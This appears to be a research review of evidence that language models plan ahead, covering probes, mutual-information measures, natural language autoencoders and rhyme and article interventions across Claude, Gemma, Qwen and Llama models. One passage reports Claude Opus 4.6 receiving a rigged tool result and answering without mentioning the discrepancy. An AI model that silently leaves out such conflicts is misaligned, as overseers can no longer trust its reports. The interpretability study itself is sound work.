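The table compares the results with text the model wrote from an empty context, from the first five tokens of the real paragraph, and from the full preceding text. Similarity is measured between embeddings. The other columns show how often another language model judged that a text was at least in a related field, and how often it judged that the text shared details with some supporting facts.

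| Source of the text | Similarity | Related field | Shared details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty context | 0.20 | 4% | – |
| Copied states | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| Linear map | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| First five tokens | 0.50 | – | 17% |
| Full preceding text | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

The hidden states at this one position carried about as much useful information as the first five tokens of the paragraph, but this doesn't mean that the model looked five tokens ahead. The linear map recovered the subject well but almost none of the details.

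An empty context is a weak baseline for measuring whether a state encodes the subject of the text. The prompts listed topics for each document to cover, so a state that represented only the document's general subject would score well. Another paragraph from the same document would be a stricter baseline.

Pochinkov and colleagues also tried to recover an outline of the whole document from the model's internal states at the end of the prompt. The outline's subject matched the real one at least moderately in 54 percent of cases, but only 24 percent of the outlines shared at least minimal details with the real outline. When they tried to recover the next paragraph instead, more than half of the results shared at least minimal details with the real text.

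They copied states from tokens around a paragraph break in the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 to see when information about the next topic appears. Across 20 pairs of topics, the text generated from these states had an average similarity to the second paragraph of 0.12 for states from before the break, 0.48 for those at the break and 0.65 for those after it. They conclude that the model plans fairly little in advance, preparing each paragraph only when it reaches it. But a state copied from the middle of a paragraph will make the model continue that paragraph, so this method could easily miss an early representation of the next topic.

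### Length, content and answers

Some properties of a response may be readable before its first token. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, trained probes to predict six of them from the hidden states that produce that token:

- the number of tokens in the response
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution
- the animal that a story introduces
- the answer to a multiple-choice question, when the model explains its reasoning first
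- whether that kind of answer is correct
- whether the model's verdict on a factual claim matches the truth.

The experiments covered four assistants with 7 or 8 billion parameters and their base models, using small neural networks as probes. The predicted lengths and numbers of steps correlated strongly with the real ones for the assistants, and positively but more weakly for the base models. Probes for the other four properties did better than chance for both kinds of model. They also did better than chance on new datasets, such as a different collection of stories, so they hadn't just learned the quirks of one dataset. Within each model family tested, the probes were more accurate for larger models.

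Dong and colleagues interpret their probes' success as evidence of planning, but they compared the probes with random guessing. A probe could beat that baseline by detecting the type or difficulty of the question. A request for an essay usually gets a longer response than a request for a date, and an obscure medical question is more likely to get a wrong answer. Post-trained models also write less varied responses, which may be why their response lengths were easier to predict.

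One argument that the probes weren't simply detecting words in the prompt is that many of the properties became readable only after several layers. But this shows only that the model had processed the prompt, which it has to do whether or not it plans. A better test would compare the probes with a predictor trained on the text of the prompts.

They also applied the probes at later points in the response. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end, which they describe as a broad plan followed by local writing and then a clearer plan. But they trained these probes on states from before the response, so the fall may mean only that the model stores the information differently in the middle, or leaves it at earlier positions where attention can still reach it.

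All the responses came from greedy decoding, so each prompt had one correct length. With plain sampling, a probe could at best predict the average length or the range of likely lengths. Dong and colleagues suggest training probes on such averages or distributions, but leave this to future work.

### Measuring shared information

*Internal Planning in Language Models* uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For variables A and B, it is

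I(A; B) = sum over all pairs (a, b) of p(a, b) × log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

Two independent coin flips share 0 bits of mutual information. A fair coin flip and a perfect copy of it share 1 bit, and a copy that is right 90 percent of the time shares about 0.53 bits with the original.

To estimate these probabilities, researchers need to count how often two states occur together, but detailed hidden states almost never repeat. The study therefore compresses them first:

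1. A neural network assigns the hidden states from the text so far to one of 256 codes. For the grammar-generated text described below, this replaces about 135,000 numbers with a single code.
2. A second network tries to rebuild the original states from the code, which trains the first to keep as much information as it can.
3. The researchers compress the final-layer state at each later position in the same way, into one of 64 codes.
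4. They count how often each pair of codes occurs and calculate the mutual information.

Neither network learns to predict future text, so the method avoids the risk that a powerful probe computes the answer itself. But the compression loses a lot of information. When the second network rebuilt the states for grammar-generated text, the error was 47 percent as large as the states, and for short paths it was 75 percent. The codes could easily miss a weak representation of text far ahead. Mutual information also can't distinguish a plan from a context that makes later text predictable.

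The study trained small models, mostly with the design of the smallest GPT-3 model, on three kinds of data. The first was text generated by an artificial grammar, with sentences of 16 to 67 tokens. Mutual information was highest with the state that determines the next token and fell to about a fifth of that level ten tokens later. A model more than twice as large showed the same rapid decline. Training the models to predict several tokens at once slowed the decline only slightly.

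In the second task, the model received the links of a network in random order and had to write a path from node 1 to the goal, node 2. Short paths had two intermediate nodes, and long paths had four. On short paths, the hidden states before the answer shared more information with the state for the second intermediate node than with the state for the first. The researchers suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal. The second intermediate node is also easier to find, because the prompt contains a direct link between it and the goal.

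On long paths, the shared information stayed fairly high, though only over four tokens. The study scales each set of results to its own highest value, so the size of the values can't be compared between tasks.

The third was ordinary web text. For this text, the study examined where information about upcoming tokens is located, not how far ahead it extends. The final layers and the most recent 16 tokens shared the most information with the state that determines the next token, though earlier text still shared some.

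### Correct paths the model did not take

Each path-finding problem had two correct paths, as well as decoys of the same length that didn't reach the goal. For the problems a model solved, the researchers tested whether its hidden states before the answer also carried information about the correct path it didn't write. The table shows how many times as much information the hidden states shared with that path as with a decoy, and the share of problems solved.

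| Training | Short: ratio | Short: solved | Long: ratio | Long: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

Ratios above 1 suggest that the models kept information about both correct paths. We would expect this from a model with good next-token probabilities, because it has to keep both paths possible until the first random draw.

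The evidence is much stronger for short paths. A model that picked one of the four main paths at random and followed it to the end would solve half of the short problems, well below the 88 to 92 percent that the models solved. Long problems had only one decoy, so the same strategy would solve two-thirds of them. The next-token model solved 60 percent, which isn't evidence that it could identify which first step led to the goal.

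The ratios for short and long paths aren't directly comparable, because the study compressed each short path into a single code but measured each node of a long path separately and averaged the results. A ratio can also be high when the amounts of information are small. For example, 0.076 bits is 7.6 times 0.01 bits.

### Why a topic is readable further ahead than a word

Exact tokens can be read from a model's internal states only a short distance ahead. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found that, in ordinary text, probes predicting the token eight positions ahead did no better than a baseline based on word frequencies. Yet Dong and colleagues predicted the length of whole responses from internal states. Both results can hold because many different texts can share the same topic or length.

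Suppose 90 percent of the stories a model writes from a prompt are about a rabbit, but no token has more than a 10 percent chance of being the eighth. A perfect probe would then predict the animal correctly 90 percent of the time and the eighth token at most 10 percent of the time.

Length can be even easier to predict, because random variations in the lengths of different parts partly cancel out. If a response has ten paragraphs and each is equally likely to have any length from 40 to 60 words, the total will be within 20 words of 500 about 70 percent of the time. Predicting the total this way requires no information about particular words or the length of any one paragraph.

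Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling, but exact future tokens are still harder to read from the model's internal states. The eighth future token depends on the seven before it, which the model has not yet computed, and a simple probe can't do all of that computation in one step.

If the topic or length of text far ahead can be read from a model's internal states, that is therefore weak evidence that the model has a detailed plan. A model could also represent the general direction of its response from the start even if almost none of the wording is readable.

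### Turning hidden states into descriptions

A probe can only detect what its designers chose in advance. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, introduced a method that describes a hidden state in ordinary language without being given a question (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The method uses two modified copies of the model. One writes a description of a hidden state, and the other reconstructs the state from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction. After training, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the hidden states.

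The researchers tried the method on Claude Opus 4.6 with a couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the descriptions mentioned a rabbit as the likely ending. They then changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in a description, converted both versions back into hidden states, and added the difference to the model's state at the line break. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

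The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. Replacing the state outright had no effect on Opus 4.6 but reliably produced "mouse" in the older Claude Haiku 3.5. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that adding a state derived from the word "mouse" might simply make that word more likely. Neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it", so the experiment doesn't show the model replacing one planned rhyme with another.

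The descriptions may also make hidden states look more like plans than they are. The copy that writes them initially learned from summaries by another Claude model, which the researchers had asked to list the features a language model would use to predict the next text. The copy is also a capable language model, so it might infer "rabbit" from a state that represents only a carrot and the sound of "grab it".

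Some of the descriptions are false. One description for the couplet quoted a phrase about a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. Claims about general themes were more accurate than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that false claims about a model's reasoning are much harder to detect than false claims about a text, which are easy to check.

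The method has also detected information well before it appeared in the output. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such cases, the eventual language appeared in the descriptions long before the model switched to it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The model seemed to represent the user as a native speaker of that language, so the descriptions may have reflected a belief about the user that later affected the response, rather than a plan to switch.

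In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. Attribution graphs, a separate method that estimates how internal features affect a model's response, also showed that the model had computed the answer while reading the question, and that this result influenced its reply more than the tool's output did.

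## Whether models act on internal plans

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so researchers also change the hidden state that carries this information and see what the model writes. Most of these experiments use rhyming couplets. The second line must rhyme with the first, so researchers know where the goal word will be and roughly what it could be, while the words before it can vary freely.

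### Ways of changing a hidden state

Suppose a model has read "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and is about to write a second line. Researchers can change its hidden states in several ways:

- **Activation patching** replaces a hidden state with one from another run. Researchers might run the model on the same line with "fear" at the end, save the state at that word, and use it to replace the state at "fright".
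- **Steering** adds a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to a hidden state. A common choice is the average state for lines that end in one rhyme minus the average state for lines that end in another.
- **Suppressing or injecting a feature** changes one component of the model's internal activity. Researchers first train an additional network, such as a transcoder or a sparse autoencoder, to describe that activity in terms of many features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature often corresponds to something recognisable, such as the word "rabbit". Researchers can then turn off an active feature or turn on an inactive one.

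If the second line now rhymes with "fear", the changed state has affected a word several tokens later, which is evidence of forward planning. Evidence of backward planning also requires the words in between to change in a way that makes the new ending more likely. Just any change isn't enough, because an intervention might only disrupt the start of the line and leave the model to finish it as best it can.

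The position of the change also matters. Any model that rhymes has to get the sound from "fright", so patching the state at that word should change the rhyme even in a model that works out the rhyme only at the end of the second line. The line break has no sound of its own, so if changing only the state there changes the rhyme, the model must have copied information about the rhyme to that position before it started the second line.

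An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret, because the model may have the same information at another position, or the researchers may have changed the wrong feature.

### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

The best-known evidence of planning comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to choose "rabbit" only at the end of the second line, where both rhyme and topic would favour that word.

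Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. An attribution graph suggested that features for the sound of "grab it" had activated them, and that the "rabbit" and "habit" features later helped produce the final word. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the choice of "like" by activating features for comparisons.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this account with several interventions:

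- When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model switched to wording that led up to "habit" instead.
- They suppressed both words and injected a feature for "green", trying each position in the prompt in turn. This affected the final word only when they did it at the line break.
- They injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70 percent of cases.

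The new lines often made sense. After a first line about the gentle light of a silver moon, the model originally wrote about a peaceful night. With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", a whole line that fits the word even though "green" doesn't rhyme with "light". This is good evidence that a representation at the line break can control both the next line's ending and the words before it.

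The 70 percent figure is weaker evidence about how often the model plans without intervention, because it measures the success of goals that the researchers supplied. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not have planned in the others, or their set of features may not have included the right words. They also acknowledge that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose successful cases to present. Jacopin (2026) points out in *Planning or Improvisation?* that they didn't publish the strength of their interventions, so anyone repeating the experiment has to guess it.

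### Choosing an article to fit the noun

Choosing between "a" and "an" requires a much shorter plan. Hanna and Ameisen tested this choice in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an accountant".

All five models usually wrote "a" when it was correct. When "an" was correct, the two smallest models always wrote "a", the middle two did somewhat better, and only the largest was right more than 80 percent of the time. In a similar test with "is" and "are", the smaller models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so their difficulty wasn't always with finding the later word.

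At the last word of the prompt, the researchers found active features for the noun that the model was about to write, such as "accountant". They then changed these features in two ways:

- In cases the model had got right, they set the features to zero. This made the correct article less likely, but almost only when it was "an".
- In cases the model had got wrong, they multiplied the features by five. This made "an" much more likely where it was correct, and had almost no effect where "a" was correct.

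This asymmetry makes sense if the model writes "a" by default and needs information about the noun to override it. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't improve the results, so the effect depended on the choice of features.

The noun features influence the choice of "a" or "an" mostly through other features, including some that promote "a" or "an". A simpler explanation would be that the "accountant" feature directly makes "an" more likely because the two words often occur together. But when Hanna and Ameisen boosted the noun features while holding all other features fixed, the effect was much weaker, and the boost did harm as often as it helped. The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, but this is less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where they found similar planning features.

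The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also had features for the planned noun, but far fewer of these were active when the models chose the wrong article. These models seem to have the same mechanism as the largest model but use it unreliably.

Maar and colleagues found a similar effect in question answering. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 20 pairs of nouns that take different articles, such as "eye" and "heart". For each pair, they calculated a steering vector from questions whose answer was one noun or the other, then added it at the question mark. In every model, this changed both the noun in the answer and the article before it. This evidence is a little weaker than the evidence from suppressing noun features, since a vector calculated this way might also carry information about the article.

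### Writing towards a rhyme

A couplet requires the model to prepare for a word that may be eight or more tokens away. Maar and colleagues used ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight" or "-ain", with 105 first lines for each. They calculated the steering vectors from 85 of each family's lines and tested them on the other 20. They added each vector to the hidden state of a single token near the end of the first line, in whichever layer worked best.

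Steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the models normally rhymed, except in two base models that already rhymed poorly. After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering. When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To test whether the middle of the line leads up to the rhyme, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the same model fill in the missing word. For instance, they checked whether it would still write "trick" when given only "And stood for years, enduring every". Even without the first line, all the models recovered the intended rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to the original one.

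The steered lines are the more convincing evidence because both lines of an ordinary couplet share a topic. A first line about the night might lead to a second line about light even if the model ignored rhyme. Steering leaves the first line unchanged, but the words before the end of the second line favour a different rhyme. Topic could still have some influence, because many common words in "-ight" have related meanings, and a steering vector might carry some of that meaning along with the sound.

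Hanna and Ameisen reached a less favourable conclusion about Qwen-3. The largest model rhymed correctly on about 60 percent of 985 first lines. At the end of the first line, they then suppressed the features for the original rhyme and boosted those for a randomly chosen new one. The larger models adopted the new rhyme in up to about 40 percent of cases, which is evidence of forward planning.

They found much less evidence of backward planning. They removed the last word from two versions of the second line, one written with steering and one without. They then had the model finish each version while they steered it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often for both, so the words written under steering hadn't made it more likely.

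Their analysis of the model's features suggests why. The rhyme has little influence on most of the second line Qwen-3 writes. When features detect that the line is about to end, they cause the model to attend to the end of the first line, where it gets the sound it has to match.

The choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement, because Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models. The tests of backward planning also differed. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the remaining words of the second line could favour the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to steer the model, so the middle words had to add to an existing influence. Hanna and Ameisen also acknowledge that their rule for finding rhyme features missed many of them, so some information about the original rhyme probably remained.

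The findings are closer than they appear, because a line can pass Maar and colleagues' test even if only its last few words lead up to the rhyme. In one of their examples, the steered and unsteered lines both began "And stood for years, enduring", but one ended with "every trick" and the other with "sun and rain". In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, they traced most of steering's effect to two attention heads, which are parts of the network that copy information between positions. Changing only these heads reproduced 59 to 93 percent of the effect in the four couplets they examined. The heads usually had their largest effect on predictions near the end of the line.

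Hanna and Ameisen likewise found that in the largest Qwen-3 model, features for a particular ending, such as "night", were sometimes active before the model wrote "in the night". Both studies suggest that these open models often prepare for a rhyme only a few words in advance.

### The line break or the rhyme word?

Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have stored its candidate rhymes at the line break. Ma and Rui tested whether Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters do the same. Their probes could predict the ending of the second line from the state at the line break, an average of eight tokens earlier. In the largest model of each family, the probes predicted the ending clearly better from the line break than from the first word of the second line, and this difference grew with model size.

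They then tested whether the models used this information. They wrote five pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear", and generated 20 samples for each pair. The table shows how often the second line took the new rhyme when they patched the states at all layers, either at the rhyme word or at the line break.

| Model | New rhyme after patching the rhyme word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
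|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied substantially on the line break. Probes found rhyme information there in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B too, but replacing it had almost no effect on what they wrote, so these two models don't appear to use it.

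When Ma and Rui patched Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time, patching at the rhyme word changed the second line's rhyme in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30. Patching at the line break began to work at about the same depth and was most effective at layer 33, where 63 percent of second lines took the new rhyme (95 percent confidence interval, 48 to 78 percent).

Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 seem to move the information from the rhyme word to the line break. When the researchers changed only what these heads carried between the two positions, 57 percent of the lines used the new rhyme. Changing randomly chosen heads had no effect.

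Five prompt pairs are a small sample, and results for individual pairs ranged from 40 to 90 percent at layer 33. But a separate steering experiment with much more data gave the same pattern in the largest model of each family. Maar and colleagues also found a strong effect at the line break in Gemma-3-27B. The only other models where they found one were the 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, which Ma and Rui didn't test.

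The patching experiment also did not test backward planning. Ma and Rui counted only the final rhymes, and their prompts included the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that".

A model that doesn't use the line break may still plan its rhymes. The word "fright" stays in the context, so the model can attend to it whenever it needs the sound, without storing a plan elsewhere. After writing "and hoped that dawn would", for example, it could look back at "fright", work out that "night" would rhyme, and write "end the" before it. This would be backward planning, but the model would have chosen its goal partway through the line. Patching "fright" would then change both the rhyme and the words leading up to it, while patching the line break would have no effect.

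### Small models that improvise

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) introduces a stricter test and applies it to Gemma-2-2B. A feature counts as planning only if it promotes a particular word that appears later in the output. Suppressing the feature must also change the next token, change at least one token between that one and the later word, and remove the later word from the output. The paper calls it improvisation when a feature promotes the word but matters only immediately before the model writes it.

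Given the carrot couplet, the instruction-tuned version of the model answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature passed the test. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last moment, when cues about sound and compulsion ("had to grab") combined to favour the word. The line rhymes reasonably well, so a good rhyme alone is not evidence of planning.

Jacopin reached a similar result by patching the base version of the same model. The model wrote the fourth line of poems that came in pairs. The first three lines were identical within each pair, except that the third ended in a different word, which set a different rhyme. Replacing the state at the line break with the other poem's, in every layer, produced the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching. The experiment was large enough to detect an effect of about 1.4 percent. However, the model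 rhymed poorly even without patching, matching the original rhyme in only 28 percent of lines.

Jacopin also injected features at the line break in four small models. In Gemma-2-2B, injecting "around" put that word first in 703 of 720 lines, as in "Around the beach he soon found out", but didn't change the end rhyme to the new rhyme family.

Among lines that didn't contain the injected word "around", the number ending in the same rhyme family fell from 17 to zero. The total number of lines ending in that rhyme family rose from 21 to 38, but this total is misleading because it includes lines that repeated "around" itself.

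Jacopin found a related problem with experiments that inject a feature at each position in turn. When the prompt ended just before the rhyme word, injection worked at only one position, as it had in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but that position was the last token of the prompt, where a feature can act directly on the next word. Even randomly chosen features had their largest effects there, though those effects were usually much smaller. An effect confined to one position is evidence of planning only if that position comes well before the word it changes.

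Jacopin chose the features for these injections differently from how Lindsey and colleagues chose theirs in the experiments on Claude. Lindsey and colleagues worked backwards from a completed line, whereas Jacopin searched for features that promote particular words. Jacopin's method tends to find features that make the model write a word immediately, and it could miss features that represent a later goal. The patching experiment avoids this problem because it replaces the whole hidden state.

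### Planning in code

Gemma-2-2B sometimes seems to plan when it writes code. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version could solve. They could classify 24, of which 13 involved planning and 11 involved improvisation.

In one task, the model had to write a Python program that sorted a list of pairs by the second item in each. Python counts from zero, so the program had to refer to that item as 1. A feature for "1" was already active when the model was about to write a comma after the name of the list. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program no longer sorted the list correctly. The comma made sense only if the model was going to add an instruction about how to sort, so this looks like a short plan.

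Another example is less convincing. The task was to calculate a tetrahedral number, which counts the balls in a triangular pyramid, and the correct formula includes the factor (n + 2). The researchers traced a plan for "2" back to the first layer at the word "find" in the instructions. But "find" comes before the instructions name the tetrahedral number, and the model's state at a word can't depend on later words, so the state at "find" can't contain a plan for this formula. Suppressing a feature there may have changed the program for some other reason.

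Nainani and colleagues' method also leaves many cases undecided. If the later word already appears in the prompt, a feature for it might represent that earlier appearance rather than a plan to write the word. If suppressing a feature turns the output into nonsense, the intervention may have damaged the model in general. They label both kinds of case "can't say".

They also gave the 24 classified tasks to the base model. It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. On the tetrahedral number task, the base model had features for "2" and for a minus sign, which led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features produced the correct one. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning improves existing plans and doesn't create the ability to plan. With so few tasks, the planning ones may also just have been harder.

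### Why the studies disagree

The couplet experiments used different models, changed different positions and measured different things:

| Study | Models | Position changed | Did the ending change? | Did the earlier words lead up to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | Yes | Yes, in the examples shown |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | End of first line | Yes, in larger models | Little evidence |
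| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1B to 32B | Rhyme word or line break | Yes | Yes |
| Ma and Rui | Three families, 0.6B to 70B | Rhyme word and line break | At the line break, only in Gemma-3-27B | Not tested |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Any earlier position | No sign of planning | No sign of planning |
| Jacopin (patching) | Gemma-2-2B | Line break | No | Not tested |

Much of the disagreement is about what to call the same behaviour, so different descriptions of one model could all be correct. For example, a model might represent the sound "-ight" at the word "fright", not use it for most of the second line, and retrieve it just before the end. Hanna and Ameisen would count this as forward planning without backward planning, because an early representation causes a later rhyme. Nainani and colleagues would call it improvisation, because no feature for a particular later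 word shapes the words before it. Ma and Rui would find that the rhyme word affects the output and the line break doesn't.

The strength of the intervention may also explain some differences. Maar and colleagues multiplied every steering vector by 1.5. Jacopin objects that the vectors ranged in size from 4 in a small Llama model to 116 in Gemma-2-2B, so the same multiplier could have very different effects. Some variation is reasonable, because each vector comes from differences between the model's hidden states, which vary in size between models. But in Jacopin's partial replication, the same method made a Llama model rhyme less often and Gemma-2-2B rhyme more often, even when the changes were of similar size.

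Models also differ, and size only partly explains how. Within Qwen-3, planning for articles clearly improves with scale. Use of the line break follows size less closely: the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model relies on it, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama model doesn't. Ma and Rui leave open whether Gemma-3-27B's design or its training is responsible.

### Ordinary prose and larger models

A couplet gives a model an unusually clear goal because its last word has to rhyme with the first line, and training data contain many examples of this. Most sentences in ordinary prose could end with many different words. This difference may be why Ma and Rui could predict rhymes about eight tokens ahead but couldn't predict exact tokens that far ahead in ordinary text.

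Hanna and Ameisen tested prose more directly with 100 openings from simple children's stories. They took the features for ending words found in the couplets and injected them into the models as they continued the stories. The models often wrote the injected word, and the larger ones more often wrote a phrase to fit it, such as "had a recurring dream". Few outputs contained the word, made sense and adapted the preceding text to fit the word, and the results depended heavily on the strength of the injection. The experiment shows that a model writing a story can sometimes work towards a goal that researchers give it, but it doesn't measure how often the model sets such a goal for itself.

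Results from one task may not apply to another. In Gemma 2, the attention heads that carried information about rhyme contributed little to question answering. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan separately for each kind of task, starting with those that reduce their training loss the most. Models probably also plan when choosing between "a" and "an" in ordinary English, because the choice comes up constantly. Results from couplets are much weaker evidence about whether a model prepares an essay's conclusion while writing its introduction.

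There are reasons to expect frontier models to plan more than the small ones tested here. In Qwen-3, both forward and backward planning improved with model size. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models generally did better on their measures than base models. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning puts more pressure on a model to plan than teacher forcing does.

Direct evidence from recent commercial models is limited. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the carrot experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, fewer than 80 percent of the lines ended in "mouse" or "house", even when the change was strong enough to eliminate "rabbit", because some of the text became incoherent. They suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens or have more influence in a layer other than the one they changed. The result supports the view that a large recent model can represent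 a likely ending at the line break, but it comes from a single couplet.

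## Whether the gap from natural language makes planning look short-sighted

Most of the evidence for planning in language models concerns planning only a few tokens ahead. Yan and colleagues argue that models can plan whole responses, and that human-written prompts make this ability look weaker than it is.

### The argument

Their argument has five steps:

1. Training on next-token prediction teaches a model to plan whole texts.
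2. The prompts people write differ from the language the model has internalised, which is the language it generates itself.
3. A human prompt therefore leaves the model more uncertain about the right response than a prompt in its own language would.
4. While it is uncertain, the model relies more on its prior, meaning its general expectations about responses of that kind. Its first plan is therefore biased towards typical responses.
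5. As the model writes, its own text makes the context more familiar. Its uncertainty falls, its plan shifts towards what the prompt asked for, and the plan then settles.

On this account, early hidden states predict later text poorly because the plan changes as the model writes. Hidden states should therefore get better at predicting upcoming text as the response grows, and the output should start out biased and then recover.

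Yan and colleagues express the idea with Bayes' rule:

P(s | I, φ) ∝ P(I | s, φ) × P(s | φ)

Here s is a whole response, I is the prompt, φ is the type of task, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The prior P(s | φ) is how common the response is for tasks of that type. P(I | s, φ), which they call the planning likelihood, measures how well the response explains the prompt.

Suppose someone asks for a sad story, and the model's prior gives happy stories a probability of 0.8 and sad ones 0.2. If the prompt is clear to the model, the prompt's likelihood might be 20 times as high for a sad story as for a happy one. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives sad stories a weight of 0.2 × 20 = 4 and happy ones 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the probability of a sad story is 4/4.8, or 83 percent. If the prompt is unfamiliar and its likelihood is only twice as high for a sad story, the weights are 0.4 and 0.8. The probability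 of a sad story is then 0.4/1.2, or 33 percent, and the model will probably start a happy one.

### Would its own text change a Bayesian's mind?

Once a model has started a happy story, that opening is evidence for a happy ending, so the formula doesn't explain why the model would then move towards the sad story.

Suppose the opening sentence is cheerful in 90 percent of happy stories and 30 percent of sad ones. If the chance of a sad story starts at 33 percent, the model writes a cheerful opening 70 percent of the time, and the chance of a sad story then falls to 14 percent. The other 30 percent of the time it writes a gloomy opening, and the chance rises to 78 percent. The average is 0.7 × 14 + 0.3 × 78, which is still 33 percent. The model's own text makes it more certain which kind of story it is writing, but on average doesn't bring the story closer to what the user asked for.

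Under plain sampling, the chain rule guarantees that the probability any model gives to an outcome at the start equals the average of the probabilities it will give later. This would hold even if, as Yan and colleagues could reply, self-generated text changed how the network interprets the prompt, and so changed the likelihood itself. That may happen, but their formula doesn't specify how. A decoding rule that favours probable tokens can change the average, in which case the rule is part of the explanation.

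Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a related requirement. When the order of data doesn't matter, as with repeated coin tosses, a Bayesian should make the same forecast for the next value as for the tenth value from now. They gave models coin tosses or numbers from a bell curve and had the models generate more. After 50 tosses, most models roughly met the requirement when they generated 25 more, but violations were more common when they generated 100 more. With the bell curve, every model in the main test except GPT-3.5 clearly violated it. Falck and colleagues conclude that the models' learning from examples in a prompt isn't Bayesian. This is a problem for any account that uses Bayes' rule to explain how a model continues a list of random numbers.

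### Experiment 1: guessing heights

Yan and colleagues tested two post-trained models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They prompted the models to guess the heights, in centimetres, of people drawn at random from the UK population. Each of 69 runs started the list with a different height between 151 and 220, and the model then added 60 guesses under greedy decoding.

They then tried to use LASSO regression to predict later guesses from a single hidden state, which has 4,096 entries in Llama and 3,584 in Qwen. LASSO predicts a value from a weighted sum of its inputs and penalises large weights, so most weights become zero. They measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in the guesses that the regression explains.

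R² was above zero in almost every layer but fell steeply with distance. At the commas, even early layers carried information about the next guesses. At the guesses, the early and middle layers mainly carried information about the current number, and only later layers carried much information about the next ones.

To see how this changed along the list, Yan and colleagues fixed the distance at eight tokens, from a comma to the third guess after it, and fitted a separate regression at each comma. R² rose as the list grew, reaching nearly 0.8 for Llama and nearly 1 for Qwen. They interpret the rise as a sign that the model's plan settles as its own text accumulates.

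The R² values may be far too high. The paper describes fitting each regression to all 69 runs and doesn't mention testing it on any others. With thousands of inputs and only 69 examples, an ordinary regression can fit any set of values perfectly, even random ones. The LASSO penalty reduces this problem but may not eliminate it. Among 4,096 random inputs unrelated to the target, the most strongly correlated one would have a correlation of about 0.45 by chance. That input alone would give an R² of about 0.2, and LASSO can combine dozens of inputs. Dong and colleagues trained their probes on 60 percent of the data, used 20 percent to choose settings and tested on the remaining 20 percent.

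Overfitting doesn't easily explain the whole result, because it could also have produced a good fit at long distances, where R² was low. But it makes the height of the curves hard to interpret. A fixed penalty also has less effect when the hidden states have larger values, so the difference between Llama and Qwen may mean little.

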